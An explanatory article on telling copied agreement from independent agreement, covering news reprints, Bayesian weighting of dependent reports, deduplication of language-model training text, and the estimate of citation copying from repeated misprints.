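# Telling copied agreement from independent agreement in the text that language models learn from

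## What is copied agreement, and why does it matter for language models?

Copied agreement is agreement among texts that repeat one another or a common source. Agreement is independent when each author found something out separately. Historians do not count a hundred copies of a chronicle as a hundred witnesses, and a newsroom that requires two sources needs two people with separate knowledge rather than two newspapers. The same problem now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers build them from enormous collections of web text. Much of the agreement in that text comes from copying, and the text seldom has reliable labels that distinguish copies from originals.

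Suppose a warehouse burns down. A reporter for a news agency (a company that supplies stories to other outlets, as Reuters does) phones the owner and writes that the fire started in the boiler room. Thirty newspapers reprint the story. Three other reporters, each working for a different outlet, watch the fire from the street and write that it started in the loading bay. There are now 31 articles in favor of the boiler room and 3 in favor of the loading bay, but only one reporter gathered information for the first account, and three did for the second.

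A *report* is one text that states a claim, so the example contains 34 reports. A *copy* is a report that takes its claim from an earlier report, whether word for word, edited or reworded. A *copy family* is an original report and all the reports that descend from it, such as the agency story and its reprints. *Apparent consensus* is the share of reports, copies included, that support a claim. In the example, apparent consensus for the boiler room is 31 out of 34, or 91 percent.

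*Independent reports* are reports whose authors gathered their information separately, so that their errors are unrelated, given what actually happened. Two competent witnesses to a fire will usually agree because they saw the same event, and their reports can still be independent. But if one witness misread the scene, that must not make the other more likely to misread it in the same way. A reprint of a news agency's story is not independent of the original, because it repeats whatever the agency got wrong.

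Real cases can be as lopsided as the invented one. In February 2010, Jonathan Stray of Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, examined coverage of a New York Times story that investigators had traced the hacking of several American companies to two schools in China. Google News listed about 800 reports of the story, and Stray read the 121 distinct versions that remained after duplicates were hidden. Thirteen contained some original reporting, which he defined leniently as at least one new quotation, and seven relied mainly on original reporting. Nine named no source. A reporter for a Chinese newspaper had visited one of the schools and found reason to doubt that its classes trained serious hackers, but no English-language outlet picked this up. Stray chose the story as a hard case, so 13 in 121 is not a general rate. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales,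 2026) linked about a fifth of a large news sample to a near-copy at another outlet.

A reprint also does not imply that anyone checked the story. A Michigan appeals court held in 1996 that newspapers need not verify a reputable agency's story unless they have reason to doubt it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story* (1996). When an agency corrects a story, reprints do not change automatically, because subscribers paste the text into their own publishing systems (Poynter, 2018).

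### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Metales and colleagues distinguish four properties that two texts may have: their wording is similar, one derives from the other, their writers gathered their information separately, and their claims are true. They separate these because none guarantees another, and a program that compares texts measures only the similarity of their wording.

Texts often have similar wording without one being copied from another. Three reporters at a football match can, without copying each other, all write in nearly the same words that the home side won 2–1 with a late penalty. Web pages can also share text that contains no claim to agree with. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that an identical drop-down menu of month names appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Metales and colleagues examined 150 pairs of articles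 that their program had flagged as copies, and 27 of the pairs were different stories that shared a login page, a paywall notice or a report template.

Copying is harder to spot when the text has been reworded. Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 news articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and number. Their program, which compares runs of five words, linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to the originals but none of the rewrites. Human authors also obscure copying without meaning to. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with detailed and different arguments that all derive from a single credit-rating report. Anyone who sees only the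 six conclusions cannot tell the two groups apart.

Bara also tested how far wording can mislead. A small language model read invented memos about a company's revenue and wrote sets of four reports, based on either one memo or four. A program then replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, in matching or differing vocabulary, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. A second program grouped the reports by similarity to count their apparent sources. Changing the vocabulary moved this count by 1.4 on average. Changing the number of real sources from one to four moved it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result shows that a method can respond strongly to wording and hardly at all to the number of real sources, but it does not give an error rate for ordinary prose, because Bara designed the stock text as a stress test.

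Two reports that did not copy each other are not necessarily independent. Researchers often publish several papers from one clinical trial, and a fault in the trial would affect them all, even if no paper took its claims from another. For this reason the Cochrane Handbook, a standard manual for reviews of medical evidence, counts studies rather than reports, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. Outlets that agree in advance on the same lie are not independent either, though they copy nothing from each other. Even sources that have never been in contact can share an error, for instance when two surveys sample the same unrepresentative population.

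An article can also be partly derived from another and partly original. In Stray's count, several of the thirteen articles with original reporting combined the New York Times account with quotations of their own. Sometimes they added little, because many newsrooms phoned the Chinese schools and heard the same denial.

Copying makes agreement weaker evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true. If the agency story is correct, all 31 reports are true, even though they rest on one phone call. Independent agreement can also be wrong. If each of the three reporters in the street errs one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, all three err together one time in a thousand.

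### How a language model learns from such text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on a *corpus*, a large body of text. The training program feeds in a passage, finds the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise *p*. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments lower the average penalty.

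Copies enter this procedure as extra weight. Suppose that all 34 reports of the warehouse fire are in the corpus and that each contains the words "the fire started in the", followed by "boiler" in 31 of them and by "loading" in 3. If the model gives probability *p* to "boiler" and 1 − *p* to "loading", the total penalty is

−31 log *p* − 3 log(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest when *p* = 31/34, or about 0.91. That is exactly the apparent consensus. If the corpus held one text from each copy family, the best value would be 1/4. The formula contains no term for who copied whom.

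The 91 percent figure is calculated for an idealised model, and a real one may give a different result. A real model uses the same parameters for every passage in the corpus, so what it learns elsewhere about boilers, warehouses and news agencies also affects its answer. The surrounding text can affect the answer too, since it may include an agency credit. Developers later train the model further to answer questions well, and predicting what an article will say next differs from judging what happened. Only experiments can show how much repetition changes a model's answers in practice.

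Developers remove repeated documents or passages from web text before training on it, a step called *deduplication*. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the steps in detail for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Web pages supplied 76 percent of that model's 5.93 trillion training tokens. After an initial filter, the developers had 38.7 billion pages.

- They computed a short fingerprint of each page's text and dropped every page whose fingerprint had already occurred. This removed 67 percent and left 12.8 billion pages.
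- They then looked for *near-duplicates*, texts whose wording overlaps beyond a set threshold. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, splits each text into overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs that both texts contain by the number that either contains. Nobody can compare billions of pages pair by pair, so a technique named MinHash condenses each page into a small signature and picks out likely matches from the signatures. The developers kept the most recently crawled page in each group, which left 9.8 billion.
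- Finally they cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the collection, such as page headers and footers, and kept at least one occurrence of each. This left 9.7 billion pages.

Three quarters of the pages were removed. Many of these came from the crawler visiting the same site more than once, so the figure does not measure how much websites copy from each other.

Developers have practical reasons for this procedure. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another documented model, cites control over which texts the model sees more than once and a lower risk that it memorises passages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, whose developers accept some wrongly removed pages in return for speed. Neither report lists counting independent sources as a purpose, and the procedure does not count them. If ten of the thirty newspapers had rewritten the agency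 story in their own words, all ten versions would probably remain.

Developers also restore some repetition deliberately. The Olmo 3 developers scored pages for quality and repeated the best ones up to seven times because this improved the model's results. Others add text written by models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists public internet text and synthetic data from other models among the training material, and deduplication among the cleaning methods. Synthetic text can restate what is already in the corpus in words that no overlap measure will match. The number of times a claim occurs in the finished corpus therefore does not correspond to the number of reports on the web or the number of people who investigated it.

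### Confidence that a claim is true, and estimates of who believes it

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities or shares and observed frequencies. A forecaster who says "80 percent" a hundred times is well calibrated if about eighty of those forecasts come true. Copied evidence can ruin calibration without changing any individual report. In another of Bara's experiments, a language model read one memo repeatedly, and a program pooled its reported estimates as if each came from a separate source, then gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. The range did so in 94 percent of 300 trials with one report, but in only 26 percent with thirty-two reports from the same memo. Each rereading narrowed the range, but the pooled estimate at its centre became only slightly more accurate.

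A model can estimate how likely a claim is to be true and how many people believe it, and each estimate can be well or badly calibrated. For example, a well-informed person thinks the claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains is almost certainly false, but still expects many people to believe it. Researchers can check the first estimate against the facts and the second against a survey. The second also requires choosing a population, since the share of believers will differ between neurologists and the general public.

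Copies affect the two answers differently. Thirty reprints add almost no evidence about where the fire started beyond the agency's phone call. They may add some evidence about opinion, because a person who reposts a claim often believes it, and readers in thirty towns may come to believe it too. But a page that a publishing system fills automatically from an agency feed reflects nobody's opinion. So a correction that suits questions of fact, such as counting one text per copy family, could distort an estimate of public belief. Next-word training rewards a model for matching a third quantity, the share of texts that make a claim, which can differ from both.

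Copied agreement raises three questions. Can anyone measure how much of the agreement in a body of text comes from copying, given that the usual tools miss reworded copies? Does copying mislead language models about the facts, or about what experts and the public think, or do the models learn enough from credits and context to discount it? Where copying does mislead them, could developers fix this by changing how they train the models?

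## How much is agreement worth when some of it is copied?

Suppose a reader of the 34 warehouse reports knows that the fire started in either the boiler room or the loading bay, and wants a probability for each. The reader can calculate these with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, but must first judge how reliable the reporters are and how much each report depends on the others.

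### Independent reports and exact copies

The rule is easiest to state in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false),

where the vertical bar means "given". Take reporters who name the right one of two rooms 65 percent of the time. Such a reporter writes "boiler room" with probability 0.65 if the fire started there and 0.35 if it did not. One report therefore multiplies the odds on the boiler room by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. A reader who began with even odds now has odds of 1.86 to 1, which is a probability of 0.65.

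For another report, the reader needs to know how likely it was, given the report already in hand:

P(new report | earlier report, claim true) / P(new report | earlier report, claim false).

If the two reports are independent, the earlier one doesn't change the probability of the later one once we know whether the claim is true, so the ratio is again 1.86. Three independent reports bring the odds to 1.86 × 1.86 × 1.86, or about 6.4 to 1, and the probability to 0.865. An exact copy would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the odds don't change. One report and two copies therefore leave the probability at 0.65, and more copies wouldn't change it.

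In the warehouse case, the agency story and its thirty reprints count as one report, which multiplies the odds on the boiler room by 1.86. The three witnesses in the street each multiply the odds on the loading bay by 1.86. That puts the loading bay ahead by two reports, with a probability of about 0.78. A reader who took all 34 reports as independent would instead put the boiler room ahead by 28 reports. Because each report multiplies the odds, that reader would put the odds on the boiler room at about 34 million to 1.

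Independent reporters will often agree. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two students who each get five out of six yes-or-no questions right must give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, even if neither looks at the other's paper. We therefore can't tell from the rate of agreement alone whether one newspaper copied another or both reported accurately on their own.

### Partly dependent reports

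Much dependence lies between these extremes. A newspaper may rewrite the agency story after making one phone call of its own, or two reporters may work from the same fire brigade statement and misread different parts of it. The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent reports that would carry as much evidence as a given set of partly dependent ones. Clemen and Winkler, who studied how to combine the judgments of experts, derived it for numerical estimates, and Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, state their result as

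effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

Here *k* is the number of reports, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The formula follows from the way errors cancel in an average. Suppose each of *k* reporters estimates the cost of the fire, with errors that are zero on average and have variance *v* (the mean squared error). If the errors are unrelated, the average of the *k* estimates has variance *v*/*k*. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the common part of the errors does not cancel, and the variance of the average is *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. The effective number is the *n* for which *v*/*n* equals that variance. The derivation assumes normally distributed errors, equally reliable reporters and the same correlation for every pair. Survey statisticians use the same expression when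 people are sampled in clusters, because neighbors tend to resemble one another.

With ten reports and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. With a hundred reports it is about 3.26, so the extra ninety add only about half of one independent report. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 3.3, no matter how many reports there are. *Consensus inflation* is the number of supporting reports divided by their effective number, so under this formula it equals 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. It is 3.7 for the ten reports and 30.7 for the hundred.

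Bara shows where ρ comes from when several readers extract a number from one document. The document's number has an error with variance σ², and each reader adds a misreading with variance ν². If the misreadings are unrelated, ρ is σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of the total error variance that comes from the document. Adding readers averages out the misreadings but not the document's error, so the ceiling on what the readers can learn together is what one person would learn by reading the document perfectly.

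That ceiling is even lower when readers misread in the same way. In the calibration runs of Bara's memo experiment, the memo accounted for about a third of the error variance. If the misreadings had been unrelated, 32 readings of one memo would have been worth about 2.8 independent reports. But every reading came from the same small language model, and the misreadings had a correlation of 0.72. This raised the total correlation between errors to about 0.81, so the 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent reports.

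Many claims on the web are true-or-false statements rather than estimates, and these require different arithmetic. Shao and colleagues built a model of this case to compare language models against. Two sources each form a yes-or-no view of some fact and are right with probability *a*. Each source then issues three reports, and each report independently reverses the source's view with probability *e*. The dependence, δ (delta), is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. The model fixes the probability that a single report is right at 0.65 and varies δ.

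At δ = 0.3, a source is right about 75 percent of the time, and each report reverses its view about 20 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source can arise in two ways: either the source held that view and nothing garbled it, or it held the opposite view and all three reports reversed it. If the claim is true, the probability of three supporting reports is

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387.

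If the claim is false, 0.749 and 0.251 change places and the result is about 0.135. The likelihood ratio is about 2.87. Because independent reports multiply the odds, dividing the logarithm of 2.87 by the logarithm of 1.86 converts the ratio into a number of independent reports, about 1.70. The same calculation at other levels of dependence gives these weights, in units of one independent report:

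| Dependence δ | Second agreeing report adds | Third agreeing report adds | Three together | Clemen and Winkler's formula with ρ = δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a dependence of 0.3 and even prior odds, the probability rises from 0.65 after one report to 0.72 after two and 0.74 after three. Three independent reports would raise it to 0.865.

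The two methods differ by about a tenth for three reports, but by much more for a large copy family. A source's reports, however many there are, cannot provide more evidence than the source's own view. At this level of dependence, that view is right 75 percent of the time and is worth about 1.8 independent reports, while the formula for numerical estimates gives up to 3.3. Using that formula for a true-or-false claim with hundreds of agreeing copies would nearly double the estimate of their evidence.

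The weights in the table apply when a source's reports all agree. If the reports split two to one, the source counts as exactly one report at every level of dependence below 1, because the dissenting report cancels one of the other two.

Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines two students who are each right five times in six and never get the same question wrong. When they agree, they are certain to be right, whereas if their mistakes were independent, the probability would be 0.96. People with complementary skills come close to this because they seldom get the same question wrong. Their errors are negatively correlated, so Clemen and Winkler's formula gives an effective number of reports larger than the actual number.

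### A report that adds a voice and no evidence

Bara gives a general condition for a worthless addition. Let Θ (theta) be the unknown fact, *R* the reports already in hand and *Z* a new report. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which *Z* reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has *R*. It is zero only if learning *Z* never changes that person's probabilities for the possible answers. A report for which it is zero is called an *epistemic Sybil extension*, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. Such a report may still have a new author, new wording and a new argument.

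For a true-or-false claim, the condition holds when the likelihood ratio of the new report is 1 whatever it might have stated. An unfaithful copy can also meet this condition. In one of Barnett's examples, a student named Chad rolls a die before each logic question. He copies his neighbor Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is usually right, Chad is right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty. But he matches Beth with probability 5/6 whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1, and his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen hers.

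However, someone who has only Chad's answer still learns something from Beth's, just as an original document can be useful to someone with a blurred photocopy. Whether a report is redundant therefore depends on which reports the reader already has.

Bara also proves that reports made solely from one body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the fact than that evidence does. Later reports can still add information that earlier ones left out. Two journalists who summarize the same 400-page inquiry will pick out different findings, and someone who reads both summaries may learn more than someone who reads one.

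A copyist may also draw on outside knowledge. A language model asked to paraphrase an article may correct a wrong date using what it learned in training. The paraphrase then contains evidence that the article lacked, even if its *provenance*, the record of where a report's information came from, lists only the article.

### Does someone who repeats a claim add evidence?

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether a layperson should side with the larger number when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He assumes that the layperson should revise her belief by the likelihood ratio. He adds that a blind follower is certain to share the guru's belief whether it is true or false. The follower's ratio is therefore 1/1, so no number of followers adds anything to the guru's own opinion.

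Someone who adopts the guru's opinions only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, also adds no evidence if that percentage is the same for true and false opinions. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The layperson needs reason to think that an extra believer was more likely to agree if the claim was true than if it was false before giving that believer any weight. For example, the believer might have made a separate observation or run a separate experiment. Or she might have heard the other expert's reasons, thought of objections that the expert had missed, and found that the objections failed.

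On this view, a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a large group that takes its opinions from a few leaders. John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people may presume independence until they have evidence against it. Goldman answered that this presumption is unsafe because people who work in one field very often share influences. It would be even less safe for news articles, because so many of them are reprints.

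Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can still count. He holds that the formal argument against counting them rests on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt reconstruct his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the probabilities in that argument measure how far it is rational for the layperson to believe something on her evidence, and a follower's choice of whom to follow can be part of that evidence. Suppose that sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record repeat her forecast without checking the weather themselves. They may be poor at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so a newcomer who hears them has more reason to trust the forecast.

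Suppose the newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80 percent of the time, or bad, meaning right 50 percent of the time. He then expects her to be right 65 percent of the time. A neighbor who never checks the weather himself repeats 90 percent of her forecasts if she is good and 30 percent if she is bad. A false forecast is more likely than a true one to have come from a bad forecaster, so the neighbor repeats 67 percent of her true forecasts and 47 percent of her false ones. He is therefore about 1.42 times as likely to repeat a true forecast as a false one, and his repetition raises the probability that the forecast is true from 65 percent to 72.5 percent.

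So Coady is right that the neighbor adds evidence, but the example does not refute Goldman's mathematics, which applies only to someone who is equally likely to repeat true and false claims. The neighbor is not equally likely to repeat both, and it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who hasn't checked a claim is. Still, even a million neighbors like him could at most convince the newcomer that the forecaster is good, which would make the forecast 80 percent likely. Three independent forecasters would make it 86.5 percent likely.

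Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. She attacked the general principle that an opinion counts only so far as it is independent of opinions already counted, which the philosopher Adam Elga had called "completely uncontroversial". Her argument concerns *epistemic peers*, people with equal evidence and equal ability to reason about it, and Barnett sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Someone who relies entirely on a peer's word does so either autonomously or blindly. To rely on it autonomously is to assess the peer's reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what one already believes.
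2. Autonomous agreement adds evidence, because the person might have rejected the claim.
3. Blind agreement adds none, but a person who believes things blindly is irrational and therefore not a peer. Irrationality already explains why the agreement is worthless.
4. So no case among peers requires the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing.

Barnett objects to the third step because "peer" can also mean someone equally likely to be right. A student who copies every answer from Beth is exactly as accurate as she is, so he is her peer in this sense. His agreement with her is still worthless, and only his dependence on her explains why.

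Another of Barnett's cases involves no irrational people. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, while a woman named Dawn judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, the chicken is equally likely to be either. Without Dawn, the millions justify a confidence of 0.9, the same as one of them would. None of them copied, and they may have discovered the method separately, but anyone who knew one verdict could have predicted the rest. The case refutes the claim that the number of people who agree matters even without independence. It does not refute Lackey's second step, because a person who might really have rejected a claim does add something by accepting it.

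Barnett also distinguishes vetting a source from repeating it. Suppose Chad looks into Beth's record, decides that she is reliable and copies her answer. His copying is evidence if it reveals a favorable assessment that nobody knew about. If everyone already knew that he considered her reliable, his copying adds nothing, and his opinion of her would count just as much if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

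Similarly, a newspaper's subscription to a news agency suggests that its editors trust the agency, so a reader who knows about the subscription learns little more from each reprint. The editors' choice of which stories to run may still carry some information, which is one reason to think that a page's duplicate count could be a rough sign of its quality.

The illustrative figures below compare these arguments by applying them to particular sources that repeat the agency's boiler-room claim. They start from 0.65, the claim's probability given the agency story alone, and include the neighbor from the weather example for comparison.

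| Repeater | Chance of repeating the claim if true | Chance of repeating it if false | Probability afterwards | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats anything | 1 | 1 | 0.650 | 0 |
| Repeats sources he judges to be good | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.725 | 0.6 |
| Checks first and catches half of all false claims | 1 | 0.5 | 0.788 | 1.1 |
| Was there and would probably object to a false claim | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.903 | 2.6 |

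A website that fills its pages automatically from the agency's feed repeats whatever the feed carries, true or false. Goldman would give its agreement no weight because its ratio is 1, and Lackey would give it none because the website does not assess claims. Coady's defense does not apply, since the software does not judge whom to trust.

An editor who checks the story before running it adds evidence on all three accounts. If she would catch half of all false claims and never reject a true one, her decision to publish is slightly stronger evidence than the word of a separate witness who is right 65 percent of the time. But the check adds evidence only if it could stop the story. Barnett notes that a student who double-checks copied answers but never changes one adds nothing. An editor who phones the same warehouse owner as the agency did adds little, because the owner will probably repeat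 the same mistake.

The last row describes a night watchman who was in the building. He hears the agency's account on the radio and may repeat it to a local paper without checking anything. If the account is true, he repeats it half the time and otherwise keeps quiet. If it is false, he contradicts it 80 percent of the time, repeats it 10 percent and keeps quiet 10 percent. His report takes its claim from the agency, yet it has a likelihood ratio of 5 and easily passes Goldman's test. On Lackey's definition he relies on the agency autonomously, because he compares its account with what he saw. The result doesn't depend on Coady's reason for counting followers, since the watchman may have no opinion about the agency's reliability.

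The watchman's silence would also have a ratio of 5. The absence of an objection is the evidence, but a count of reports would include him only if he spoke. The inference also requires that he heard the claim and that an objection would have reached the reader. On the web, objections may not reach the reader, as with the Chinese reporter's doubts about the Google hacking story.

### Counting each source once

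A common way to correct for copied agreement is to count each source once. This gives the correct answer for exact copies that nobody checked, but it discards evidence when reports are only partly dependent. Shao and colleagues calculated how much accuracy this loses in their model of two sources with three reports each. They averaged the squared difference between the correct probability and the one each rule produces, so smaller numbers are better.

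| Dependence δ | Count all six reports | Keep each source's earliest report | Keep each source's majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

At a dependence of 0.3, keeping only each source's earliest report is less accurate than counting every report, with a typical error of about 15 percentage points against 10. Taking the majority verdict of each source's reports also gives each source one vote, but it cuts the error to about 7 points because it corrects for early reports that may be garbled. The model has only two sources with three reports each, so we can't infer from it which method would be more accurate for a copy family of hundreds. The limit on what one source can contribute implies that a full count would do much worse there.

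Deduplication keeps one page from each group of near-duplicates, so it resembles the rule that keeps one report. When pages match almost word for word, the dependence is close to 1 and little evidence is lost. Deduplication would be a poor choice for a copy family in which some newspapers had added their own reporting. That family should count as more than one report but fewer than its number of texts, depending on how much of its own reporting each newspaper did.

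Nobody can tell how much agreement is worth from the agreeing claims alone. Bara considers two reports that make the same claim, each from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. At even prior odds, the probability that the claim is true is 0.70 if one report is a copy of the other and 0.845 if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports and their reliability must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 0.072 in at least one of them.

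## How do repeated misprints reveal how much was copied?

Mistakes can reveal copying that correct claims don't. Two newspapers that name a warehouse's owner correctly may have learned the name separately. If both misspell it in the same odd way, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third source. A *shared error* is a mistake that appears in two texts and is unlikely to have arisen twice by chance. The reference lists in scientific papers are a good place to look for shared errors. They give the journal, volume, year and first page of each cited work, and authors easily mistype a digit. Readers seldom notice these mistakes, and thousands of papers may cite the same work.

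Simkin and Roychowdhury used such misprints in *Read before you cite!* (2002) to estimate how many authors take a reference from someone else's list instead of going to the original paper. Their data came from the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), whose database records which papers cite which. They later extended the study to twelve famous physics papers. Their main example is a 1973 paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless that begins on page 1181 of volume 6 of the *Journal of Physics C*.

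### The simple estimate

By late 2002 the database listed *N* = 4,301 citations of this paper, and *T* = 196 of them had a misprint in the volume, page or year. Two misprints count as the same only if they agree in every digit. By that rule there were only *D* = 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

So 45 citations introduced a misprint and the other 151 repeated one. Suppose that everyone who repeated a misprint had copied it, and give the other 45 the benefit of the doubt by assuming that they went to the original. The share of authors who consulted the original, *R*, is then

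*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

The assumption about the 45 is too generous, because someone who copies a reference can mistype it too. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, reach the same formula without it. Each distinct misprint was repeated (*T* − *D*)/*D* times on average, or about 3.4 times, counting copies of copies. Copyists don't know which references contain misprints, so they should copy a correct reference about as often as a wrong one. Each reference taken from the original is then copied about 3.4 times on average, and references taken from the original make up 1/(1 + 3.4), or 0.23, of the total. This argument extends the result from the 5 percent of citations that contain a misprint to the 95 percent that don't.

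### A model of how misprints spread

The simple estimate doesn't account for copyists who add a new error while copying a misprint, or for the way citations accumulate over time. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which citations arrive one by one. Each new author finds the cited paper in the reference list of a randomly chosen earlier paper. The author looks up the original with probability *R* and takes the reference from there, and otherwise copies it from the list. In both cases, the author makes a new misprint with probability *M*.

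A new citation can add to the total of misprinted ones in two ways. The author may make a new misprint, which has probability *M*. Or the author may copy, with probability 1 − *R*, make no new mistake, with probability 1 − *M*, and happen to copy one of the misprinted citations, which are a share *T*/*N* of those available. The total therefore grows at the rate

d*T*/d*N* = *M* + α*T*/*N*, where α = (1 − *R*)(1 − *M*).

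After many citations the misprinted share settles down. *T* then grows in proportion to *N*, which means that d*T*/d*N* equals *T*/*N*, and solving the equation gives

*T*/*N* = *M*/(1 − α) = *M*/(*R* + *M* − *RM*).

If every new misprint is different from the earlier ones, the number of distinct misprints is *D* = *NM*. Substituting *D*/*N* for *M* and solving for *R* gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*).

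For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper this is 0.230 × 4,105/4,256, or 0.22. The correction is small because few authors make a new mistake while copying.

The model also predicts how often individual misprints recur. Let *F*(*K*) be the number of distinct misprints that occur exactly *K* times. A misprint joins this group when someone copies one that has occurred *K* − 1 times, and it leaves the group when someone copies it again. For *K* above 1, therefore,

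d*F*(*K*)/d*N* = α[(*K* − 1)*F*(*K* − 1) − *K* *F*(*K*)]/*N*.

Once the shares have settled, *F*(*K*)/*F*(*K* − 1) = (*K* − 1)/(*K* + 1/α). For large *K*, *F*(*K*) follows a power law, falling in proportion to 1/*K*^γ, where γ = 1 + 1/α. If *R* is 0.2 and *M* is 0.01, γ is about 2.3, so misprints that occur twenty times should be about a fifth as common as those that occur ten times. The Kosterlitz and Thouless misprints roughly follow a power law with an exponent close to 2.

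That fit is weak evidence for any particular value of *R*. The exponent hardly changes with *R* when *R* is small, and for some of the twelve papers the fitted exponent would make *R* negative. Simkin and Roychowdhury instead relied on the total *T*, which is roughly proportional to 1/*R* and so responds strongly to copying.

### Correcting for a short history

A misprint that first appeared in 2001 had little time to spread by 2002, so a count made then understates how much authors copy. The growth equation can allow for this. The first entry is the paper itself, which is correct, so *T* = 0 when *N* = 1. With that starting point the solution is

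*T*/*N* = *M*/(1 − α) × (1 − *N*^(α − 1)).

Solving this equation numerically for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper gives *R* = 0.17. At that value, the misprinted share has reached only about 78 percent of the level at which it would settle.

The correction matters most when nearly everyone copies. If nobody had consulted the original, an average misprint would have appeared only about eight times by the 4,301st citation, so *D*/*T* would be about 0.12 even though *R* was zero. In the model, *D*/*T* falls as citations accumulate, because the average number of appearances approaches the natural logarithm of *N*. Someone who compared papers by *D*/*T* alone could wrongly conclude that authors are less likely to look up the more famous ones.

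Simkin and Roychowdhury also simulated the process because an equation for the average can mislead when a few early misprints happen to spread widely. They scattered 45 new misprints at random among 4,301 citations, let the simulated authors copy, and repeated this for values of *R* from 0 to 0.9. The more often a value produced exactly 196 misprints, the more probable it is given the data, and the median of the resulting distribution for *R* was 0.15.

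Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, give the results for all twelve papers. Five of them show how widely the estimates vary:

| Cited paper | *N* | *T* | *D* | *D*/*T* | Growth formula | Corrected for short history | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosterlitz and Thouless, 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Wilson, 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.11 | no solution | 0.10 |
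| Feigenbaum, 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1987 | 1,717 | 33 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Bak and Tang, 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The equation has no solution for Wilson's paper because its 263 misprints exceed the 239 predicted even if everybody copies. The excess could be luck, since almost 5 percent of simulations with *R* = 0.2 produced at least 263 misprints.

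When Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed a single *R* for all twelve papers and combined the simulations, the median *R* was 18 percent, and *R* was below 34 percent with 95 percent probability. In a statistical test, the data were compatible with *R* = 0.2 for every paper, but a test on twelve papers would detect only large differences between them. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* that authors copy about 70 to 90 percent of scientific citations.

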